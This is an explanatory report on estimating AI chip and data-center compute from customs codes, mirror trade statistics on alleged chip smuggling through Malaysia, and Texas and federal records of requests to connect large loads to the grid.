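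Two of the codes could still be useful to an official who can see them. The dutiable code, 9903.79.01, probably covers mostly chips bound for China, since Nvidia has to bring H200s through the United States first and most American uses are exempt. Importers can't reclaim the duty when they re-export the chips, so dividing the duty collected by 0.25 would give the declared value of those shipments. For example, $100 million in duty would mean $400 million of chips.

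The other is 9903.79.03, for chips bound for US data centers, which CBP defines as facilities with more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI. An importer who uses this code states what the hardware is for, which an ordinary entry never shows. But filers report the value of the goods under the ordinary code, and the usual monthly tables are organized by that code, so they do not separate data center chips from other imports.

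Better customs codes don't seem imminent. The Commerce Department owed the president a report on data center chips by July 1, which could have led to changes in the tariff, but it had not published one by late August, according to Stan. The Business Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* (2026), a Reuters story from late November, reported that the broader chip tariffs were still unannounced. The new tariffs the administration proposed that month exempt servers and chips from most of the countries involved, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. When a whole category is exempt, importers have no reason to separate accelerators from the other goods in it.

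### The Minneapolis Fed's basket of 645 codes

In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, looked for every customs code connected with building AI infrastructure, rather than for the code that contains AI chips. He gave a language model more than 18,000 ten-digit codes, with information on the industries they belong to, and had it rate each code's relevance to AI as high, medium or low. The model rated 645 as high, according to *Much more than microchips* (Horwich 2026). Only about half of the trade in these codes is computer hardware. The rest is electrical equipment, networking, cooling and materials, including refined copper.

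In January 2026, imports of the highly relevant goods were 111% above their monthly average for 2023, while imports of goods with low relevance were down 14%. Imports of the highly relevant goods were about 73% higher in 2025 as a whole than in 2023. Conversable Economist's *How AI Boosts International Trade* (2026) quotes a passage that mistakenly gives 73% as the January figure. Waugh also calculated that the US goods trade deficit in 2025 would have been nearly $200 billion, or 16%, smaller without the AI boom. US exports of AI-related goods rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, which offset some of the growth in imports.

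The dollar level is less certain than the growth. Horwich puts AI-related imports in 2025 at $379 billion, but in the paper's abstract they are 23% of all US imports. If they were 15% of about $3.08 trillion in 2023 and grew 73%, they would have come to roughly $800 billion by 2025. The $379 billion may cover only computer hardware, though Horwich does not say so.

Waugh's comparison group is the most useful part of the design. The two groups of goods moved together until early 2024 and then separated, which is good evidence that the AI buildout, rather than general demand, drove the increase. He got similar results when he varied the prompt and when he used a coarser method without a language model, which supports the way he sorted the codes. But the codes themselves are broad, and each one is either in the basket or out of it. If a tenth of the copper goes to data centers, the basket includes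 all the copper.

The paper also doesn't separate prices from volumes, as Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) notes. If servers became twice as expensive, import values would double even if no more chips arrived. The basket also rose much more slowly than compute, because it started from a large base of goods unrelated to AI and because each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve. Epoch AI's estimate that newly added compute grows 2.5-fold a year implies about a sixfold increase over two years, while the basket little more than doubled between 2023 and January 2026. The basket is useful for dating the boom and finding its suppliers, but not for measuring how much compute arrived.

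### An example: $1 billion of server imports

For an estimate of compute, it is better to start from the server code and make the assumptions explicit:

H100e = import value × AI share ÷ price per accelerator × H100e per accelerator

The AI share is the fraction of the import value that comes from AI servers. The price per accelerator includes its share of the price of the rest of the server. **All the prices and shares below are illustrative assumptions, not market data.** Suppose AI servers make up 80% of the $1 billion, or $800 million. An H200 counts as 1 H100e and a B200 as about 2.27.

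| Price per accelerator | Accelerators | H100e if all are H200s | H100e if all are B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: $30,000 | 26,700 | 26,700 | 60,600 |
| Middle: $40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 45,500 |
| High: $60,000 | 13,300 | 13,300 | 30,300 |

The estimates in the table range from 13,300 to 60,600 H100e, a factor of about 4.5. Using the high price instead of the low one halves the result. Changing the chip model has a slightly larger effect, a factor of 2.27. Varying the AI share from 60% to 100% would change the result by a factor of 1.67.

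That overstates the uncertainty, because faster chips cost more. The billion dollars buys 26,700 H100e if the chips are H200s at $30,000 each, and 30,300 if they are B200s at $60,000. An analyst who assumes the wrong chip can therefore still estimate the total closely, provided the assumed price belongs to that chip. Combining one generation's price with another's performance is a more serious error. Once the price and the model match, the AI share becomes the largest source of error.

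The quantity field can narrow down that share. Suppose an entry total shows 1,000 machines worth $100 million, an average of $100,000 each. If an AI server with eight accelerators costs $320,000 and an ordinary server $10,000, the proportion of AI servers, x, follows from:

320,000x + 10,000(1 − x) = 100,000

This gives x ≈ 0.29. AI servers are then 29% of the machines but 93% of the value, and they contain about 2,300 accelerators. The method works best for a single country and month, because the data then mix fewer kinds of machine. It fails if importers count machines differently, for instance if one enters a rack of 72 accelerators as a single machine and another enters each tray separately. Some lines of the US schedule don't require importers to report a quantity.

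At the middle row's values, the whole $143.2 billion from the first half of 2026 corresponds to 2.9 million H100e if every accelerator was an H200, or 6.5 million if every one was a B200. Neither figure is adjusted for chips that crossed the border more than once.

### Double counting and other systematic errors

Suppose a $30,000 accelerator module arrives in Texas from Taiwan under customs code 8473.30. The importer sends it to Mexico, where a factory builds it into a server, and it comes back under 8471.50 as part of a machine worth $40,000 per accelerator. US import statistics then include $70,000 for one chip. Subtracting the $30,000 export to Mexico corrects the total. According to Horwich, Waugh believes some AI-related trade does cross the Mexican border several times.

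Counting only complete servers would avoid this problem, but it would miss every server that an American factory builds from imported modules. It is better to count both codes and subtract exports. Census reports exports of American goods separately from "foreign exports", which are imported goods that leave the country essentially unchanged. H200s that stop in the United States on their way to China should also appear as foreign exports, if the exporter reports them correctly.

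Worldwide exports of integrated circuits and data-processing machines totaled $1.55 trillion in 2024, according to World Trade Atlas, but this total can count the same chip more than once, at different stages. Re-exports inflate the figures further. Hong Kong imported $219.3 billion of integrated circuits in 2024, more than mainland China's $199.8 billion, although Hong Kong is mainly a trading hub. Gaps between what two countries report for the same trade can help trace re-exported chips.

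The country of origin can also be misleading. Mexico and Taiwan each supply about a quarter of US imports in Waugh's basket, but a server from Mexico may contain accelerators from Taiwan. The origin recorded under the server code is a better guide to where servers were assembled than to who made their chips.

Declared values cause a less visible error. Related companies can set the price at which they sell to each other, often for tax reasons. AI Analytics attributes the US trade deficit with Ireland almost entirely to drug companies that do this. For AI chips, companies that design their own may be a bigger problem. When Google imports TPU servers from a contract manufacturer, the declared value should be close to what it pays the manufacturer, without the profit margin that Nvidia adds to its GPUs. If the declared value is $12,000 per accelerator and an analyst assumes $40,000, the estimate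 will miss 70% of the chips. Estimates from customs data are therefore likely to undercount Google's and Amazon's own accelerators relative to Nvidia's.

Data on Taiwan, the most important exporter, are also hard to find in international databases. The United Nations trade database, UN Comtrade, does not list Taiwan as a reporting country, so GTAIC reconstructed Taiwan's trade from its partners' figures. BACI, a research database built on UN data, puts Taiwan under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), so a search for Taiwan returns nothing. That category was the largest exporter of integrated circuits in 2024, with 23.9% of the world total.

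The US Census data list Taiwan separately and are far more current than the BACI figures that World Trade Atlas used in June 2026, which ended in 2024.

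## Finding diverted chips in mismatched customs records

When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs should record an import. Economists call these paired records mirror statistics and compare them because a large gap can point to goods that one side hid. The comparison suits AI chips because the seller has more reason to hide a shipment than the buyer. A trader who sends restricted Nvidia chips to China breaks US rules, and since July 2025 a trader in Malaysia also needs a Malaysian permit. Within China, selling export-controlled chips is legal, according to Epoch AI. Chinese figures may therefore include servers that the exporting country's figures leave out, although Beijing has restricted some Nvidia imports since 2025.

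### Why honest records differ

Two countries' figures for the same trade rarely match, even when everyone reports honestly. Most countries exclude international freight and insurance from the value of exports but include them in the value of imports, which typically adds several percent. Goods that leave in late December appear in the importer's statistics the next year. When trade is growing fast, this delay makes the exporter's total larger than the importer's, so it can't explain why an importer's total would be larger.

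Most countries, including China, record an import as coming from the country where the goods were made, while exporters name the last destination they know of. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it on to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. Goods in transit also cause mismatches, because a country may leave out of its trade statistics anything that only passes through a free trade zone. Customs offices also classify the same machine differently, as the United States and Taiwan did in July 2025.

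Suppose $10 million of servers reaches China by one of these routes:

| Case | Malaysia's server exports to China | China's server imports from Malaysia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale, both sides declare servers | $10m | $10m | 0 |
| Malaysian-made servers, legal sale through Singapore | 0 | $10m | $10m |
| Exporter declares components, importer declares Malaysian servers | 0 | $10m | $10m |
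| Both sides declare components | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taiwanese-made servers pass through Malaysia, importer declares Taiwanese origin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A legal sale can leave the same gap as a smuggled shipment, and some smuggling leaves no gap at all.

### The $3 billion gap between Malaysia and China

The best-known application to AI hardware is Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, from Epoch AI. The paper reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Freight explains almost none of the $3.2 billion difference, since adding 10% for shipping and insurance would raise Malaysia's figure only to $0.66 billion.

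The title's "consistent with" is the right strength of claim, because legal trade could also contribute to the gap. Servers are now routinely built in Malaysia. Citing Economic Daily News, TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in the state of Johor in 2023, and that the American manufacturer Super Micro added capacity there for up to 5,000 racks a month. Some of these machines contain no restricted chips, and selling them legally to China through Singapore would widen the gap.

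Other customs data could help distinguish the two explanations. If Japan and Germany also record far more servers from Malaysia than Malaysia records sending them, the cause is probably how Malaysia keeps its statistics. If the gap appears only with China and opened only after the US tightened its controls in October 2023, smuggling becomes much more likely. Subtracting one country's figure from the other's, as above, assumes that the normal gap is zero.

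Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia soared in December 2023, shortly after the US tightened its chip export controls. The timing is some evidence of diversion, but Malaysia was also building data centers quickly, and buyers had a legal reason to stockpile before a US rule that was due to take effect in May 2025.

Court records describe individual shipments that fit the pattern. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China. The charges are still unproven. According to Outlook India's summary of the indictment, one shipment of 27 servers worth about $7.6 million went to Kuala Lumpur before a buyer based in China received it.

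Prices from Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases give a rough conversion into compute. In a case that involved only H100s, the hardware cost about $25,000 per H100-equivalent. In the alleged Megaspeed diversion, which consisted mostly of newer Blackwell chips, it cost about $15,300. So, if the whole gap consists of smuggled AI servers:

$3.2 billion ÷ $25,000 = 128,000 H100e

$3.2 billion ÷ $15,300 ≈ 209,000 H100e

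These are manufacturers' prices. Epoch AI says resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times as high, so if Chinese importers declared what they paid on the black market, the gap might represent only half as much compute.

### What false declarations do to the statistics

On June 5, 2026, inspectors in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million). The paperwork described them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit point, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported that on October 15 inspectors found another 30 servers in the same zone, worth about $12.2 million and declared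 as electric components. Both shipments were bound for another Asian country that officials did not name.

A false declaration makes the published totals wrong. Had the June shipment left as declared, Malaysia would have recorded its $13 million under computer parts, or not at all if it treated the cargo as transit. The October shipment might have been recorded under yet another category. An analyst who compares only the server codes would see a gap but could not tell whether the missing exports were under a different code. Adding the server and parts codes together in both countries' records would recover the June servers but not necessarily the October ones.

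The total volume of diverted chips is hard to estimate from the seizures. Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* reports that officials linked one syndicate to at least five cases, with seizures totaling more than 100 million ringgit. The June and October seizures alone add up to 102.4 million ringgit. At the October exchange rate, 100 million ringgit is about $24 million, less than 1% of the $3.2 billion gap, though the gap covers the two years before. Inspectors may have caught a tiny share of a large trade, or much of the gap may have an innocent explanation.

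The Malaysian government can compare customs records better than outsiders can because it has the individual filings. In November 2026 its trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia, and whether legally, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips, so officials have to start from ordinary customs declarations, which have classification problems.

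### Shipment records and Chinese tenders

Commercial data firms offer individual customs filings from some countries. The filings often name the seller and buyer and include a free-text description of the goods, which may identify the chip model. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), a Reuters story, cites records from one such firm, ImportGenius, showing that the Indonesian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026.

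C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that gets most of its funding from the US government, searched Southeast Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The chips included A100s, H100s and the AD102 series, which Nvidia also uses in gaming cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. One Hong Kong importer, Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, about two-thirds of the $13.4 million if that total includes all of them.

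Even with this detail, intent is hard to prove. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, so companies can have legitimate reasons to ship chips there from Taiwan. Irregular paperwork is better evidence. Some high-value shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, and some declared values were suspiciously round.

C4ADS searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the suppliers were small companies without credentials.

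Both totals are small. At $30,000 a chip, $13.4 million buys about 450 chips, and it is about 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the trade because it counted only chips that documents mention by name. Its search would miss a server declared as components, and private companies in China don't have to publish tenders. The study shows that restricted chips took these routes, which the aggregate trade figures can't show, but its totals can't be used to estimate how many.

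Tenders for data centers that don't exist yet can overstate how many chips a country has. In 2025 Bloomberg found plans for about 115,000 H100s and H200s in investment approvals, tenders and company filings for projects in western China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). US officials then believed that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached the country. Epoch AI has since estimated that between 66,000 and 440,000 were smuggled in during 2024 alone, so the officials' figure was probably much too low.

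### Estimating smuggling from indictments and press reports

Epoch AI's figure comes from a simulation that draws random values for each uncertain quantity thousands of times and collects the results. The simulation estimates smuggled compute twice, once from the chips that left legal supply chains and once from the black market in China. Neither estimate uses trade gaps.

For the supply side, Epoch AI listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of the compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in storage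 or elsewhere outside China, and Epoch AI's range for the number that reached China starts at zero. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Epoch AI then reduces the total for false or exaggerated allegations and divides it by the share of smuggling that investigators detect. With its typical values of 80% for accuracy and 25% for detection, a simplified version is:

282,000 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e

The simulation's median is lower, about 530,000, because it also allows for chips in each case that never got to China. The detection rate affects the estimate most. The simplified calculation gives more than 2.2 million at a 10% detection rate and 282,000 at 80%. There is little direct evidence for any particular rate. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its main text gives an uncertainty range of 10% to 80%, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

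The black-market estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then raised the result because some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a reseller. The median is about 700,000 H100e. Combining the two estimates gives 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

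The two halves agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent because several cases appear in both lists. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of black-market sales in mid-2025, many of them Supermicro servers, which may be the same machines as in the indictment. Agreement with other estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the black-market method follows one that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used for 2024, and ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e started from the Center's figure.

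The Malaysian trade gap is a more independent check, because its errors come from customs practice rather than from what prosecutors and journalists happen to discover. At manufacturers' prices, the gap equals a fifth to a third of the 660,000, which is plausible for one route among several. It can't be added to the simulation's total, since the same servers may be in both. The check isn't fully independent, because one of the simulation's two largest cases, Megaspeed, has an import total that probably comes from shipping records and so would depend partly on customs data.

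The Information alleges that a network of companies in China and Singapore, including Megaspeed, helped move about 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify the claim, according to Outlook India. If it is true, it could nearly double the compute in Epoch AI's case list, because Megaspeed's missing chips on that list are mostly Blackwells and would overlap little with these. But $7.5 billion is about twice the value of all the servers China recorded as imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, so most of the hardware would have had to reach China by another route, under another code or origin, or outside those two years.

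### Tracing a server rack by serial number

Customs forms don't require serial numbers, but manufacturers keep them. In November 2026 Bloomberg found the serial number of an Nvidia GB300 NVL72, a rack of servers with 72 Blackwell chips, in Chinese loan documents. Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan, and the bank's filings to regulators identified the rack. Bloomberg entered the number into a public warranty database, which listed the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte and a matching model, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, formerly controlled Megaspeed.

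Three days later Gigabyte said it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. It said the rack was a sample unit, sent with all the required export permits and a signed agreement against diversion, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the rack had got to Shanghai. AsiaOne reported that no US official or Taiwanese prosecutor had contacted the company about it.

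The export from Taiwan was probably recorded correctly, and the rack still counted toward Malaysia's stock after it had left the country. The serial number linked the first buyer to the final location, but not to the route between them. It also showed that a specific restricted machine was in China, which the trade gap alone could not establish.

Loan records without serial numbers are weaker evidence. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) describes a registry at China's central bank that lists up to 764 AI servers and modules as security for financing. One entry covers 128 servers with 1,024 graphics processors and a combined speed of 989 petaflops (quadrillion operations per second). That is about 966 trillion operations per second for each processor, close to the H100's 16-bit rating of 989 trillion. But the H800, which Nvidia could legally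 sell to China until October 2023, has the same rating. Reuters says the records don't establish that the chips were banned, or when and how the equipment entered the country.

Manufacturers' lists would be more useful if governments could compare them with the machines in data centers. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks. If the disclosure included serial numbers, inspectors could look for each rack at its buyer's site, and a missing rack would be a lead even if every customs form was false.

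## Requests to connect data centers to the grid

The Nvidia rack that Bloomberg traced to Shanghai draws roughly 130 kilowatts. About 600 such racks would draw 78 megawatts, not counting cooling, and a Texas site of that size has to go through a formal process before it can take power from the grid. The developer's request includes the location where the servers are meant to run, which a customs declaration does not.

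### What a developer files

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, defines a large load as one or more facilities at a single site with a combined peak demand of at least 75 megawatts. The developer files a connection request with the utility that owns the local transmission lines. According to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025), the developer must state the peak demand and the date it wants power, and supply a schedule of the steps in which demand will rise to that peak. It also pays a fee. The utility then notifies ERCOT, which gives the project an identification number.

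| Stage | What happens | Category in ERCOT's public monthly chart |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Developer files megawatts, date and schedule with the utility | No Studies Submitted |
| Study | Utility models the effect on the grid; ERCOT reviews the results | Under ERCOT Review, then Planning Studies Approved |
| Agreement | Developer signs a contract, posts financial security and tells the utility to start building | None |
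| Energization | ERCOT allows the site to switch on; the site starts to draw power | Approved to Energize but Not Operational, then Observed Energized |

The chart has no category for the agreement, the stage that would be most useful to forecasters. Its "Planning Studies Approved" category includes both developers who have signed and paid and developers who are still deciding whether to do so.

The chart gives only totals. According to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), ERCOT sends project details to the utilities and is building a portal where customers can look up their own projects. Developers don't learn much about each other either. ERCOT gives the utility a list of nearby projects to include in its study, and a developer that attends the planning meeting has to leave when confidential information comes up.

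### 474 gigawatts of requests

Requests to connect large loads to the Texas grid totaled 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and about 226 gigawatts in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. The total exceeded 438 gigawatts by June 2026. In late July ERCOT (2026) told a state Senate panel that it was tracking about 474 gigawatts, some 90% of it for data centers. The requests total more than five times the highest demand ever recorded on the Texas grid, which is a little over 90 gigawatts.

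Very little of the requested load is running. By November 2025, 5.3 gigawatts of large loads had switched on in ERCOT's grid, about 2% of the queue. ERCOT's April 2026 report put the figure at 5.9 gigawatts, with another 3.2 gigawatts approved but not operating. Operating load grew by about 0.6 gigawatts in those five months, while developers requested well over 100 gigawatts more.

The 5.9 gigawatts is a better starting point than the 474 for estimating how much compute Texas has now. But ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) explains that the figure adds up the highest demand each site has ever reached. Because the sites peaked at different times, the total overstates what they draw together. It also includes cryptocurrency mines and factories, and omits large sites that connected before ERCOT began tracking them in 2022.

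### Batch Zero and the pause

Utilities used to study each request separately. By the time they finished one study, other developers nearby had asked for power, which made the result out of date. Jeff Billo, an ERCOT vice president, called this a "study doom loop", according to KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026).

In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, approved a process that studies many projects together. The first group is called Batch Zero. ERCOT sorts the requests into three tiers: base load, which gets all the power it asked for without another study; studied load, which may get only part of it; and excluded load, which has to wait for a later batch. ERCOT made a provisional sorting in September, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*:

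| Tier | Projects | Gigawatts | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 | 325 MW |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 | 809 MW |
| Excluded load | 373 | 302.2 | 810 MW |

The less advanced projects are about two and a half times as large as the base-load projects, so counting megawatts gives the most weight to the least certain projects.

The tiers add up to 735 projects and 496.5 gigawatts. The whole queue in August had more projects, over 1,800, but less power, so the two totals must come from different lists or dates. Dividing one by the other would not give a valid completion rate.

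On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers that were seeking connections. ERCOT responded by pausing Batch Zero and halting approvals to switch on data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. The audit consists of a questionnaire, which covers matters such as energy and water use, and a check that Batch Zero projects are ready to build. Developers can pass the check with documents such as permits and a lease or deed, Texas Public Radio reported. ERCOT's reports are due on December 10. As of November 28, there was no public sign that the pause on connections had ended, although the state had resumed issuing environmental permits to data centers.

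The governor's pause will distort the Texas figures for some time. Energized load may stay flat through the winter even if developers are building as fast as before. Construction can continue at sites that ERCOT had already approved, and the pause does not apply to data centers that generate their own power or to parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised her own moratorium after she takes office in January.

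### Why the total is not a forecast

Developers only had to fill out an information form to join the queue, according to KXXV's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. A speculator could therefore request a gigawatt before finding land, a lender or a tenant, then try to sell the place in the queue along with the site. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Texas commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here."

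Some requests are duplicates. A company that wants one 500-megawatt data center may request power at three sites and build at whichever gets it first. The requests would then total 1,500 megawatts for a single project. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Texas now requires developers to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state. This would not reveal duplicates in other states, such as Ohio or Georgia.

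Even a serious project doesn't draw its full request on the first day. A campus with several buildings enters the queue as one large request and then takes power one building at a time, over months or years. For example, Oracle told investors in September that it had received six of the eight buildings at its campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI converts those six buildings to 618 megawatts, or about 103 megawatts each.

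The queue also leaves out data centers below 75 megawatts, which don't go through the large-load process. ERCOT had counted 157 projects between 25 and 75 megawatts by April. A site with its own power plant and no grid connection generally falls outside the process too, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026). If developers respond to delays by building their own gas plants, the queue will shrink while compute grows.

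### What deposits and site rules do to the numbers

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to make speculative requests more expensive. Applicants have to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and show that they control a site. The law also sets a minimum study fee of $100,000, but that is only $100 per megawatt for a one-gigawatt request, so the site and upgrade rules matter more.

A draft standard contract published by the commission's staff in November would go further by making customers pay the full cost of their connection facilities and basing their minimum bills on the peak demand they contract for. A developer that contracted for 1,000 megawatts and used 400 would pay for the difference. If the commission adopts the contract, the megawatts in signed agreements should become a much better guide to what developers expect to use.

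Rules like these can make a queue shrink abruptly without any change in construction, so a drop in the total after a new deposit requirement mostly reflects the requirement. Deadlines can make a queue grow. Applications for the next Texas batch open only in summer 2027, which gives developers with doubtful projects a reason to apply for the current one. ERCOT has proposed yearly batches partly to reduce this incentive.

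Site control is also weak evidence about AI, because a developer can lease land before it has a tenant or any chips on order.

### From a queue to a forecast

ERCOT did not discount connection requests in its preliminary forecast for 2032, which it based partly on information from utilities. The forecast had a peak of 367,790 megawatts, about four times the record, with more than 250,000 megawatts coming from large loads. ERCOT cautioned that the figure "is not a prediction of what will be built".

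ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave the commission two ways to correct the forecast. One was a realization rate. ERCOT would take the computing projects it had identified in 2025 that were due to switch on by March 1, 2026, and calculate the share that had done so. Because these projects were close to completion when ERCOT identified them, the rate would be too high for a project planned for 2032. It would also count a project that opened two months late as a failure.

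The commission chose the other method, which replaces the utilities' figures with the base-load tier of Batch Zero. Using September's provisional figures, that would cut the large-load part of the forecast from more than 250 gigawatts to 66.4. In effect the commission assumes that every base-load project will be built and that no other project will. This is reasonable for planning power lines, which have to be able to carry everything a customer is entitled to draw. An estimate of future compute has to allow for some failures in the first tier and some successes in the others:

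expected load = requested power × chance of completion × share of the schedule completed by the target year × share of requested power actually drawn

ERCOT published a figure for the last term in its 2025 forecast, which counted new data centers at about half of their requested power because existing ones had drawn roughly that share. The other percentages in this example for 2030 are illustrative.

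| Tier | Requested (GW) | Chance of completion | Schedule completed by 2030 | Share drawn | Expected load (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base load | 66.4 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 18.6 |
| Studied load | 127.9 | 30% | 40% | 50% | 7.7 |
| Excluded load | 302.2 | 5% | 10% | 50% | 0.8 |
| Total | 496.5 | | | | about 27 |

The forecast is about 5% of the requested power. The base-load tier has 13% of the requested megawatts but makes up more than two-thirds of the forecast. The excluded tier adds less than a gigawatt, so doubling its projects' chance of completion would hardly change the forecast. Doubling the chance for studied projects would raise the forecast to about 35 gigawatts.

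The share of requested power that data centers actually draw has the largest effect on the forecast. Raising it from 50% to 80% brings the forecast to 43 gigawatts. The historical 50% may be too low for AI data centers, because some of the sites ERCOT measured were still filling up with servers, and because companies with expensive accelerators have a strong reason to keep them busy.

The 27 gigawatts can't be added to the 5.9 gigawatts already running, because sites that are already connected can also be in Batch Zero. It would still be a large increase, since at the pace of late 2025 and early 2026 Texas would add only about 1.4 gigawatts a year and have roughly 12 by the end of 2030. Unless connections speed up a great deal, the percentages in the table are too high.

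The table also treats the projects' outcomes as independent. A new moratorium, a shortage of transformers or a fall in AI investment would stop many of them at once, so the realistic range is much wider than the one found by changing one percentage at a time.

### Federal orders and the large-load registry

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states but has no comparable authority over the Texas grid. On June 18, 2026, it issued separate orders requiring the operators of six regional grids, which together serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity demand, to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) reports that the orders define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that has a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, connects above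 69 kilovolts, and does not share a site with a power plant. The orders call for studies that take 60 to 90 days, milestones that show a project is ready, and financial commitments that rise as the project advances.

These rules would produce more comparable data than operators have now. With a common size threshold and dated milestones, an analyst could in principle calculate completion rates by stage for each region. FERC also wants operators to post the cost of grid upgrades online, which could show where large projects are going even if customers' names stay confidential.

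The operators' proposals, most of which arrived in November, are less uniform. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes a public dashboard in the Midwest and public summaries of upgrades in New York. California would leave local utilities in charge of connections. New York would treat facilities within two miles of each other as one load if they are also close together on the grid, so that a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting up a campus. FERC has not imposed a single national rule, and the orders don't apply to utilities outside the six regions.

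The most useful new record may be a registry at PJM, the grid operator whose territory runs from Illinois to New Jersey and includes Virginia's data centers. PJM has no queue for large loads. Utilities send it their expected additions every year, and it decides how much to include in its forecast, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). For the near-term years, utilities need firm customer commitments, such as a service contract. They must also ask each customer whether it has made the same request elsewhere. PJM posts the utilities' presentations, so outsiders can compare the claims of twelve companies.

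On October 9 FERC rejected most of a PJM plan for large loads, including rules for cutting off new customers that did not bring their own power supply (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). It left in place a registry of large loads, which PJM was due to launch three days later. Utilities have to report customers that use large amounts of power at a single site (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). In November PJM proposed to FERC that the registry also list every load of 50 megawatts or more and record its current service as a baseline, and that PJM be required to study any increase (The Vanguard USA, 2026, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*).

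Unlike a queue of requests, the registry would list sites that already have service. If PJM kept old versions, it could subtract one year's baseline from the next to get the growth in large loads, without guessing what share of requests are completed. It would still need to separate data centers from other large loads, such as steel mills. The threshold would also leave out a 40-megawatt data center, and the registry would not show the compute an operator gains by replacing old chips with faster ones without using more power.

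### Britain's queue of signed contracts

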